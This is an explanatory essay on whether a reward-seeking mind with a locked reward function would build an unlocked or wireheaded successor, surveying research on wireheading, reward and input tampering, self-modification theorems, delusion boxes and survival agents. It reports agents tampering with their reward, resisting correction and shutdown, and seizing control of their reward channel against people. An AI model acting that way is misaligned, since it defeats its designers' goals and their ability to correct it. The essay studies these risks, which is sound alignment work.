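# Would a mind with a locked reward function want to build an unlocked successor?

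## What are a locked reward function and an unlocked successor?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from a number it receives after each action, called the *reward signal*. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens into that number. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the learner one goal, to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

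A learner with that goal can do what its designer wanted to encourage, or it can act on the reward mechanism to raise the number directly. Researchers call the second option *wireheading*, after the wires in an experiment on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats would work for electric stimulation of certain regions of their brains. Thompson recounts in *James Olds* (1999) that one rat, after 24 hours without food, learned to run to the spot where the current came on and never went on to the food a little further along.

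A designer who wants to prevent wireheading can lock a mind's reward function so that the mind cannot edit it. ("Mind" here means anything that learns from reward or pursues it.) A sufficiently clever mind might then build an unlocked successor, a second mind that can edit its own reward function. Whether the first mind would gain anything by this depends on what it wants and on whether the second mind's reward counts for the first mind at all.

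### What a lock covers

The textbook framework for reinforcement learning already locks the reward function. Sutton and Barto treat anything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment. They always place the reward computation there because it defines the task, even when the computation happens inside a robot's own body. The learner may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to change the rule, since the boundary marks the limit of its control rather than its knowledge.

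That is a mathematical convention, though, and it need not hold for real machines. In practice, the reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and a capable learner might find a way to access it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things the learner could then do.

*Reward function tampering* changes the rule. One of their hypothetical cases is a machine that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write an update of its own, which swaps the original function for one that always pays the maximum. *Input tampering* leaves the rule alone and corrupts the information that goes into it. Here their example is a self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver. The car discovers that it can appear to be at its destination without going there, and it stops driving. Its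 reward function still pays for arriving, exactly as the designer wrote it. (The extreme form is the "delusion box", a device that gives a machine control over everything its reward function receives.)

Everitt and colleagues also built a toy world for each kind, in which a learner pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. In one version, two settings determine whether a rock or a diamond gives a reward of +1 or −1, and the learner can flip a setting by standing on its tile. A learner that maximizes the reward it receives will turn both settings to +1 and then push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In the other version, the learner can't reach the settings, but it can add fake diamonds to its own view. It covers its view with them and walks to the goal area. Locking the reward function would stop the learner from changing the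 settings, but not from adding fake diamonds to its view.

So when someone calls a reward function locked, it matters whether its inputs are locked too. In an experiment reported in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave learning agents three artificial needs that grew over time and rewarded them for reducing those needs. The agents could never change the reward formula, but in some runs they had an extra action that reset all the needs to zero. The task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents learned it in 71 of 80 runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

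The other 78 agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the strategy that would have earned them the most reward. Metoyer calculated afterwards that an attempt that failed at the task could earn at most 0.75, however often the agent pressed the reset, and that some way of solving the task earned more on every layout checked. The best strategy was to press the reset once or twice and then solve the task. The experiment is good evidence that an open input can ruin a task while the reward function stays sealed, but much weaker evidence about what a mind that plans well would choose.

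Writers use the word "wireheading" in different ways, and some reserve it for tampering with the reward function. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) apply it to any manipulation of the measuring process, including its inputs, which is the more useful sense here. They distinguish it from ordinary reward hacking, where the learner exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with the measurement. The distinction is blurry, because one of their examples of ordinary reward hacking seems to fit Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering just as well. In that example, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

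Africa and Ting also tried the case with no lock. They had two small language models grade their own answers and used the grade as the reward. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

### How far a lock can be trusted

Locks of this kind predate most of the theory about them. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb and goals in search of interesting discoveries. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and the surest way to make no errors was to do nothing. Lenat fixed this by separating the reward function's code from the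 code that Eurisko could modify.

Roman Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, lists making the reward function inaccessible (hidden, encrypted or hardwired) among many proposals against wireheading. Yampolskiy compares this to people and animals, who have mostly had no direct access to their own neural wiring, and judges that it will probably work for early machines and for any machine below human intelligence. Yampolskiy expects it to backfire with superintelligent machines, for three reasons taken from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A machine without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access. A superintelligent machine would probably break the security or get at the function through a third party. And if it realised that its designers had restricted it on purpose, it might try to influence them by any means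 necessary.

These predictions are not based on experiments, but Everitt and colleagues also do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as machines grow more capable. Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level, even though many researchers believe that such machines would choose not to wirehead.

Building a successor is similar to the remark's case of a third party who picks the lock, but only the third party changes the first machine's own reward. A successor is a new mind with its own reward function, and building it leaves the old lock in place.

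### Unlocked and wireheaded successors

The *creator* is a mind that builds another mind, the *successor*. The successor may replace the creator or run beside it. An *unlocked successor* can edit its own reward function, whether or not it ever does. A *wireheaded successor* has its reward fixed at the maximum, whatever it does.

A mind without a lock need not end up with a maximal reward and nothing to do. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the learner could edit its own reward function, but only by flipping settings that went no higher than +1, so after its edits it still had to push things around to earn anything. An unlocked mind might also leave its function alone because it cares about something else. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess machine whose goal is to win games, so it has no use for a falsified tally of wins.

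Conversely, a wireheaded mind could have a locked reward function and never want to unlock it. Everitt and colleagues note that a learner has no motive to tamper with a function that already gives the maximum reward in every situation. Such a function also gives the learner no reason to prefer one action to another.

### The Lebowski theorem and the easier copy

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach posted the claim that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idler in the film *The Big Lebowski*. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes it as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known thought experiment features an AI that turns first the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. In Bach's view, such a machine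 would see how much work lay ahead and arrange to stop caring about paperclips. An earlier version of the idea appears in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, where a smart machine first works out whether it is easier to do the task or to get out of it.

Bach offered no proof, and "theorem" is part of the joke. But Africa and Ting prove a related result. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work brings at most *r*, which is less than 1, and another action is always available and always brings exactly 1. Then a mind that maximizes the reward it receives will take that action every time. Even one step of honest work loses at least 1 − *r*, and the mind cannot make up the loss later because no future is better than a steady reward of 1.

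The proof assumes that the mind seeks a high reward number and that it can hack its reward. A complete lock makes the hack impossible. Whether a superintelligent AI would seek the number in the first place is more contested. According to the essay *The Lebowski Theorem*, which tries to make the most charitable case for Bach's idea, most alignment researchers reject the theorem because they think such an AI would understand its goal well enough to see that hacking its reward does nothing to achieve it.

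The essay also mentions several shortcuts that an AI might prefer to a hard task. It could bribe a human to change its source code, fire gamma rays into the memory that holds its score, or make a copy of itself with an "easier" reward function. The copy is less clearly a shortcut than the other two, because the easier function raises the copy's score and not the original AI's. The original would still be rewarded under its old function if it kept running, and would receive no more reward if it shut down.

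The copy's reward could be worth as much to the original as its own, or a fraction of that, or nothing. Bach's phrase "its reward function" doesn't settle this, because once there are two machines it could refer to either one's function. A reader's comment under the essay describes a simpler motive for building another AI. An AI that hacks its reward directly will be switched off within days, the reader suggests, so it does better to build a second AI to keep the first one's reward at the maximum until the sun burns out. In that case the second machine works for its creator's reward, so the ambiguity doesn't arise.

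The value of an easier copy depends first on what its creator wants. A *signal-seeking* mind ultimately wants to receive a high reward signal itself. A *content-seeking* mind ultimately wants whatever its present reward function rewards, such as sorted samples or won games. A *reward-shaped* mind has values that past reward helped form, and those values need not involve reward.

### A mind that sorts samples

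A small example lets us compare these creators on the same figures. A mind sorts samples in a laboratory. At the end of each day, its reward function gives it a reward equal to the share of samples it sorted correctly, so the reward lies between 0 and 1, and it averages 0.6. The lock covers the function and its inputs, so the mind can neither rewrite the function nor feed it false counts. The mind has 100 days left.

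The mind could spend the first 10 of those days building a wireheaded successor. It would have less time for sorting, so it would earn only 0.2 a day while building. From day 11, the successor would receive 1 a day for 90 days and sort nothing. The mind could then keep sorting or stop permanently.

| Choice | Creator's own reward | Successor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | none |
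| Build, then go on sorting | 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.6 = 56 | 90 × 1 = 90 |
| Build, then stop | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 90 × 1 = 90 |

The creator loses 4 units of its own reward by building the successor and another 54 by stopping afterwards. The successor collects 90 units, which is more than the creator could collect in any of the three cases, but those units may or may not count for the creator.

The example depends on some simplifications. A unit of reward on day 100 counts as much as a unit on day 1. The successor doesn't help the creator with the sorting and needs no looking after. Both minds use the same reward scale, with a maximum of 1. Yampolskiy points out that a machine able to edit its own code could award itself a million points for an action that used to bring one, so without a ceiling the successor's total could be any number. The ceiling means that a successor that was merely unlocked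 could at best match the wireheaded one's 90.

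## Is building a successor the same as changing oneself?

In their 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff treat rewriting one's own code and building a second machine as the same act. On their view, a mind that modifies itself builds a successor and then lets the successor replace it, and it makes no difference in principle whether the new code runs on the old computer or another one.

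Researchers still work in these terms. Abram Demski's project description *seeking collaborators* presents the tiling problem as the question of when one agent, the "predecessor", will choose to modify another, the "successor". Demski adds that people usually picture the two as one agent at different times. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) likewise group making tools, building successors and plain learning in *Embedded Agency* as ways for an agent to become more capable. In each case the agent has to make sure that whatever comes next still pursues the original goals, a problem they compare to succession in a royal family.

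If building a successor is the same as changing oneself, theorems about minds that edit their own reward functions should also show what a mind gains by building an unlocked successor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) contains several such theorems.

### Choosing the next reward function

At each step of the model, the agent chooses an action with two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world. The other picks the *utility function* that the agent will have at the next step. The environment then responds with a *percept*, which is whatever the agent observes.

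A utility function takes the history of actions and percepts and returns a number from 0 to 1, so it serves as a reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the percept includes a reward, and the utility function returns that reward. An agent that wants to leave itself unchanged chooses the utility function it already has.

The agent can make any edit at any step, and edits are free. Everitt, Filan and colleagues exaggerate this ability on purpose. They reason that if an agent with complete freedom leaves its utility function alone, an agent with fewer opportunities to edit will too. They also assume that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility functions depend on which edits it has made, so no utility function in the model can assign lower utility just because the agent has edited itself.

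Choosing the next utility function is close to choosing the next mind. Any way of behaving maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 when the latest action fits that behaviour and 0 otherwise. An agent that can choose any utility function can therefore choose how its successor will act.

Each step's utility also counts only γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a utility fixed at 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is the most any agent can get. An average of 0.6 per step is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

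The paper's running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves and receives a description of the board and a reward, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its designer hopes it will look for good moves. But the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it will type the command depends on how it values the future.

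### Three ways of valuing the future

Let u₁ be the function the agent starts with, u₂ the one it picks at step 1, u₃ the one it picks at step 2, and so on. Let hₖ be everything that has happened by the end of step k. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

| Type of agent | Value of a plan | Who the agent assumes will choose its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + …] | The agent as it is now |
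| Ignorant | E[u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …] | The agent as it is now |
| Realistic | E[u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …] | The agent as its edits will have made it |

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the function it will have at that step. It wants its future selves to be satisfied by their own standards, whatever those are. It is the closest of the three types to a signal-seeking mind.

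A *realistic* agent scores the whole future with its present function and correctly predicts that an edited version of itself will act on the edited function. A content-seeking mind would plan in roughly this way.

An *ignorant* agent also uses its present function, but it plans as if its edits to itself would not affect what it does later. Designers who think of an agent as separate from its world, and so unable to alter itself, will typically build an ignorant one.

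The sample sorter from the earlier example shows how much the three valuations can differ. Suppose it has no lock, each day is one step, and γ = 0.9. It can go on sorting, or it can sort for one more day and replace its function with one that always returns 1. After the edit, sorting no longer affects its utility, so assume it stops.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of the edit |
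|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic sorter gets the full 10 because it scores even the day of the edit with the new function. The ignorant sorter wrongly expects to keep sorting in both cases. The realistic sorter counts 0.6 for the last day of sorting and nothing after that.

### What each agent does with the edit

Theorem 14 generalizes the 10 in the table. A hedonistic agent that always picks the utility function that returns 1 everywhere gets a value of 1/(1 − γ), whatever it does in the world. No utility function returns more than 1, so no other plan can have a higher value. The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its own later behaviour, because the constant function gives every behaviour the same score.

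The hedonistic chess agent will therefore type the command. Afterwards it only needs to make sure nobody restores the old function. This is wireheading in the broad sense, although Everitt, Filan and colleagues use the word only for tampering with the evidence or reward that comes from outside the agent.

Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that are identical except for an extra edit in one of them. The edit doesn't appear in the formula for a plan's value because the agent scores everything with its present function, expects its present self to choose every action, and holds beliefs that don't depend on edits. The agent is therefore indifferent to the edit and may wreck itself by accident. In the paper's terms, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer has modified itself.

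The main result, Theorem 16, is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal *policy* (a rule for choosing actions), then at every later step its current policy will do as well, according to u₁, as the original policy would have done.

The proof works forward one step at a time. The agent's first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose it has acted optimally so far and is considering a next policy that would respond badly to some percept. Because the agent gives every percept some chance of occurring, adopting that policy would have a lower expected value, measured by u₁, than making the same move in the world and keeping the original policy. An agent that acts optimally won't adopt it, so the next policy is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

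Theorem 16 concerns edits to policies, but for a realistic agent, editing the utility function is one way of changing the policy. A realistic chess agent won't type the command that makes its utility function constant, because it can see that the resulting version of itself would have no reason to win at chess.

The theorem allows some editing. A realistic agent may rewrite its code to run faster, for example. It may also adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations its own choices never lead to.

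### Ties and small mistakes

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a result similar to Theorem 16 in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard asked whether an agent designed not to fool itself might edit its utility function so that it would fool itself. In the paper, a policy takes the history so far and returns both an action and the policy to use next. Hibbard proves by contradiction that the best policy never replaces itself (Proposition 4). If some replacement did strictly better, its advantage would have to come from a better continuation, but the best policy already picks the best continuation by definition.

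That proof assumes the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard thinks this is reasonable, since an agent has no reason to make the effort of modifying itself without a gain. But when self-modification takes no effort, an agent with two equally good options may take either. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, while Proposition 4 shows only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself.

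Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that Proposition 4 is true even of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent never sees an edit as a strict improvement, so under Hibbard's condition it would never make an edit. The condition therefore does not distinguish an agent that understands what an edit would do from one that does not.

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall short of the best achievable value by up to a small amount ε. They found that the loss from self-modification can grow exponentially with time. By step t, the agent may have modified itself into one that loses as much as ε/γ^(t−1) from then on, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

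The reason is discounting. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a total loss of 10 that begins at step 45 counts for only about 0.097 at step 1, which is within the agent's margin of error. Such an agent could agree today to a chain of edits that leaves it worthless by its own present standards within 45 steps. The loss never exceeds 0.1 if designers care only about discounted value as seen from step 1, but it is a serious problem if they added the discount merely to make planning manageable.

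These are worst cases, not predictions for every such agent. Tětek and colleagues also found that imperfect knowledge is much less dangerous than imperfect optimization. If a perfect optimizer's utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, with γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 compared with an optimizer that has the correct function, and this limit doesn't rise over time. When they set ε to zero, they recovered Theorem 16 with a shorter proof.

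The result matters for successors because a line of successors is a series of edits. A creator that plans almost perfectly could start a line that ends in a wireheaded mind, even if the creator would never choose to build one directly.

### A lock is a choice of one

In this model, a locked agent has only one utility function to choose from, u₁, so u₂, u₃ and all later functions are also u₁. The hedonistic formula then becomes identical to the other two. No edit can change how the agent behaves, so the three types also make the same predictions about their later actions. All three sorters now value sorting at 6, and none can reach 10 by editing. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that restricting the choice to one function gives the standard reinforcement learning agent.

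A lock makes a hedonistic agent behave like a realistic one, but the agent is still hedonistic. If someone removed the lock, the agent would edit its reward function at the next step.

This lock doesn't protect the inputs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rule out a realistic chess agent that tampers with the chess program to get high rewards without winning.

The other part of the action, which affects the world, also stays free. A locked agent can still move things and write programs for other computers, so a capable one can build a second mind. In the model, building one would count as an ordinary action in the world, like a chess move, rather than as picking a new utility function.

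### From an edited self to a separate successor

The conclusion about realistic agents also applies fairly easily to building a separate successor. A realistic creator predicts what would happen if it built the successor and scores the result with its present function, so it doesn't need to decide whether the successor is a new mind or a later version of itself.

Fallenstein and Soares build this indifference into their model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Their agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment, so modifying itself is the same kind of action as moving a robot's arm. Even leaving itself unchanged is a choice about what will exist at the next step. One reason they give is that a self-improving machine might spread itself over many computers, and then no single computer would be "the agent".

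Strictly speaking, Theorem 16 doesn't cover a separate successor. It assumes that edits are free, that the world doesn't react to them, and that only one agent acts at a time. A second machine takes time to build, it takes up space in the laboratory, and its creator may keep running beside it. But the central step of the proof survives, because the creator still compares its options by u₁. A wireheaded successor sorts no samples, and building it uses up days that could have gone to sorting. A realistic sorter therefore has no reason to build one. (The later work on reward tampering analysed the same kind of motive with causal diagrams.)

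The hedonistic verdict is harder to apply to a successor. Suppose a locked hedonistic sorter builds a second machine whose utility is fixed at 1. The lock keeps the sorter's own later functions, u₂, u₃ and so on, equal to u₁. The second machine's function doesn't appear in the hedonistic formula, so its utility adds nothing to the value of the plan.

We get the other answer only if we count the successor as the creator's next stage. The successor's function then replaces the creator's in the formula once the successor takes over, and Theorem 14's reasoning applies again. The model assumes this for edited agents in how it numbers their functions, since whatever function is in place at step 2 belongs to the same agent that acted at step 1. Everitt, Filan and colleagues don't argue for this assumption, and they hardly need to for an edit made in place. But it needs an argument when the successor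 is a separate machine, because if the creator keeps running beside it, there are two candidates for the next stage and the formula has room for only one.

On Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's view, editing oneself just is building a successor, so a mind should treat its edited self's reward and a successor's reward alike. The view doesn't determine whether the mind should care about them. If it cares about its edited self's reward, it should care about a successor's too. But if it doesn't care about another machine's reward, it would have no reason to care about its edited self's, and it wouldn't want to make the edit. Which of these is right depends on whether a successor can be the same mind as its creator, which is a question about personal identity.

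Even a hedonistic mind that fully counts its successor as its next stage may be eager to edit itself yet decline to build a successor if it discounts future reward, because an edit happens at once and building takes time. In the earlier example, the sorter earned 0.2 a day during ten days of building, and its successor then received 1 a day. If γ = 0.9 and both options run on indefinitely, building is worth about 4.8, compared with 6 for continuing to sort. Building would be worthwhile only if it took six days or fewer. Without discounting, the ten-day project would yield 92 over 100 days, compared with 60 for sorting.

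### What an unlocked successor does with its freedom

If a creator does build an unlocked successor, the same theorems apply to the successor. A hedonistic successor wireheads as soon as it can. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worry most that it would then act as a "survival agent", which cares only about staying in existence to enjoy its maximal utility and could be hard to stop. They also think it might not care whether someone shuts it down, and they don't work out which of these to expect.

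A realistic successor leaves its utility function alone and may even use its access to prevent changes. If its designers got the function wrong and try to correct it, the successor will resist. If they built the function to change as the successor learns, the successor will want to modify itself so that learning no longer changes the function. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

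A realistic successor with the sorter's own reward function would sort samples and receive only the reward that sorting produced. A creator that wanted its successor to receive the maximum reward of 1 every day would have to make it both hedonistic and unlocked or, more simply, fix its reward at 1 from the start.

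## What does a mind that wants its own reward signal gain from a successor?

A signal-seeking mind gains nothing from the reward a separate machine receives, because it wants reward only for itself. But it can gain from the other machine's work if that work raises the mind's own reward.

A precise version of such a mind is the reinforcement-learning agent in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Its utility at step t is the reward, between 0 and 1, in its latest observation:

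u(hₜ) = rₜ

As before, hₜ is the history up to step t. The agent adds up the utility it expects over a fixed number of future steps, counting each step equally, and takes the action with the highest total. Ring and Orseau based this agent on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study what an ideal reward maximizer would do.

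The hedonistic agent in the previous section scored each future step with the utility function it would have at that step. Ring and Orseau's agent reads its utility directly from its observations, so it can raise its utility by changing what it observes.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model an agent that can alter its own reward signal. Every observation passes through a *delusion box* before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes the box's program. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to replace every reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and take in information.

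Their Statement 1 is that the agent will use the box to maximize its utility. The agent may not be sure that the box exists, so let p be the probability it gives to that, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. It then compares two values:

- If it tries the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't. The value is at least p.
- If it doesn't try the box, it expects r when the box exists and can get at most 1 when it doesn't. The value is at most p·r + (1 − p).

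Trying the box is certainly better once p > p·r + 1 − p, which simplifies to

p > 1/(2 − r)

The sample sorter from the earlier example averages 0.6 a day, so its threshold would be 1/1.4, or about 71%. An agent that earned almost nothing honestly would need only a little over 50%, and one that earned close to 1 would need to be almost certain.

The 71% is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that honest work would bring a perfect reward in a world with no box. If the sorter expects a reward of 0.6 from honest work whether or not the box exists, it should try the box once p passes 60%. If it can try the box without interrupting its sorting, it should do so at any p above zero.

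Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's formally written arguments are not complete proofs, but Statement 1 follows almost immediately from the definition of the agent. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, illustrates the same point with a small grid containing one special tile. An agent that visits the tile can replace every later reward with about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules.

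The sorter's lock covers its inputs as well as its reward function, so the sorter has no delusion box. But a mind that wants its own reward signal still finds its utility in its own observations. A successor's reward of 1 arrives in the successor's observations, so the creator's own reward would be no higher if it watched the successor receive it or read about it in a log.

### Why a reward seeker tries to survive

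Ring and Orseau next make the agent mortal by storing its program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original and 0 otherwise.

Statement 6 is that the best reinforcement-learning agent and the best survival agent behave identically if the reinforcement-learning agent has a delusion box and knows exactly how its environment works. The result also requires that only one other program can ever replace the agent's own, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.

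The agent keeps the box at 1 while its own program is running, since anything less would not be optimal. Once the simpleton takes over, the box outputs 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is in place, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they make the same choices.

Ring and Orseau think that real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box could behave this way "under reasonable circumstances". That is plausible, but the result depends heavily on the reward being 0 once the simpleton takes over. The agent's utility depends on what comes through its reward channel, whichever program is running, so if the simpleton left the box at 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced.

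The *Simpleton Gambit*, a thought experiment described on LessWrong, shows the difference. An agent can accept an extremely high reward in exchange for losing the ability to choose any further actions. A utility maximizer would accept. If the sorter had 100 days left and could fix its signal at 1 by paralysing itself, it would collect 100 instead of 60. If a false offer would leave it paralysed with no reward, it should accept when it is more than 60% sure that the offer is real.

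So a signal-seeking mind protects the flow of reward into its own channel, and protects itself because that flow usually stops without it. In Ring and Orseau's formula, a successor that took over the creator's channel and held it at 1 would be as good as survival. (Whether the creator would still exist to receive that reward is a question about personal identity, discussed in a later section.) A separate successor receives reward through its own channel, so that reward has no value in the formula.

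### The sorter's choice

A sorter that wants its own reward signal counts only its own total. In the earlier example, the creator's total is 60 if it doesn't build the wireheaded successor, 56 if it builds it and keeps sorting, and 2 if it builds it and stops, so it does best not to build.

These figures assume that shutting down brings a reward of 0 and that no reward is lower. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied what happens when rewards can be negative in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The probabilities that AIXI uses can add up to less than 1, and Martin and his colleagues interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death then works like a state in which the reward is 0 forever, which is the worst possible outcome if the agent's rewards run from 0 to 1 but the best if they run from −1 to 0. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal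 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the resulting behaviour of agents with negative rewards as suicidal.

Suppose the sorter's designers subtract 1 from each day's reward. Sorting for 100 days now brings −40, and shutting down at once brings 0. Building the successor before shutting down brings −8, because each of the ten building days brings −0.8. The sorter would therefore want to shut down at once, without building the successor first.

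With ordinary positive rewards, a signal-seeking mind might avoid building powerful successors even when they promised to be useful. Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 5 that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If it becomes confident enough that an action would delete its program, even for a single step, it will never try that action again and so never find out if it was wrong. A creator that behaves like a survival agent could avoid building a mind more capable than itself for the same reason.

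### Helpers

A successor doesn't have to replace its creator. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing goals that make an AI accept correction, distinguishes sub-agents, which an agent creates to work for it, from successor agents, which take over from it. A mind that wants its own reward signal has an obvious use for a sub-agent.

Suppose the sorter spends the same ten days building a helper that prepares the samples, which raises the sorter's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9. The sorter collects 2 while building and 90 × 0.9 = 81 afterwards, for a total of 83.

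| What the sorter builds | Its daily reward afterwards | Its total over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 60 |
| A helper that works | 0.9 | 83 |
| A wireheaded successor that does nothing | 0.6 | 56 |
| A wireheaded successor that uses up resources | 0.5 | 47 |

Building the helper increases the sorter's total reward if it raises the daily reward above about 0.64 and the sorter has enough time left. If the reward afterwards is 0.9 a day, building is worthwhile only if at least 24 days remain. A sorter that discounts each day by a factor of 0.9 wouldn't build the helper even if both options ran forever, because building would be worth about 4.4 and continuing alone 6.

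A wireheaded successor has no reward-based reason to help, because it receives 1 whether it prepares samples or not. It might help anyway if its creator gave it a fixed routine to follow, but its reward would not be the reason it helped. The creator also couldn't offer it more reward for helping, because it already receives the maximum.

The successor could also harm the sorter. If it receives its reward only while it is running, and it plans ahead, it has the same reasons to protect itself as the survival agent. It might take electricity or laboratory space that the sorter needs. In the last row of the table, this lowers the sorter's daily reward to 0.5, and the total falls to 2 + 90 × 0.5 = 47, which is less than the sorter would have received by building nothing.

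The creator therefore has the same problem with its helper that its designers had with it. Suppose the helper is also a signal-seeking mind, and the creator rewards it for each sample it prepares. If the helper can edit its reward function, it will set its reward to 1 and lose its reason to prepare samples. A signal-seeking creator would want to lock its helper's reward function.

The sorter might still build an unlocked helper if a lock took too long to install, but it would gain nothing from the helper's freedom to wirehead. Let q be the chance that an unlocked helper wireheads itself straight away and drains resources, and assume it otherwise works as planned. The sorter then expects 83 − 36q units, which is more than 60 as long as q is below about 64%. But even with a 10% chance of wireheading, the sorter loses 3.6 units on average. It loses 0.7 units for each extra day of building, so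 it would be worth spending up to five more days to install a reliable lock.

### Helpers that act on the creator's reward

The best helper for a signal-seeking mind would raise its creator's signal directly. If a helper could hold the sorter's reward at 1 from day 11, the sorter would collect 2 + 90 = 92. This helper would have to keep working on its creator's behalf, but it wouldn't need a high reward of its own either.

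A complete lock rules this out, but the possibility gives a signal-seeking mind a reason to look for gaps in its lock. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make an influential argument that advanced agents would do so in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an agent that must learn its goal from its observations, and conclude that it can never fully separate the message from what the message is about. If its designers send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what mattered, and no observation can refute this.

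Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in The Conversation with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two theories, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number the camera sees, because the two numbers have always matched. It can test the theories by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. From then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from accidents and people.

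The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Four of them explain why the agent would run the test. The agent forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the theory its designers intended. Running a test also has little downside. The other two assumptions connect the test to a disaster for humanity. An agent with enough possible actions can probably find some way to gain control of its reward, and a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents who try to stop it.

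The sorter example shows why the agent's time horizon matters. Suppose its inputs were open and it saw a 10% chance that it could set its own signal to 1. A test takes one day, during which the sorter earns nothing. If the test succeeds, it earns 1 a day from then on, and if the test fails, it goes back to earning 0.6 a day. With 100 days left, testing is worth 99 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 63.4, compared with 60 for sorting. With five days left, testing is worth 2.56 and sorting is worth 3. Testing is worth more than sorting only if more than 16 days are left.

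Cohen accepts that some agents would never run the test. He writes that an agent that only plays chess would find "reward comes from winning" so much simpler than a theory about computers and their memory that the second theory wouldn't be worth testing. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has too little to gain from it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes another exception, an agent that judges each action by the worst prediction among its plausible theories. One of those theories predicts that tampering will displease the agent's operators and bring little reward, so the agent leaves its reward alone.

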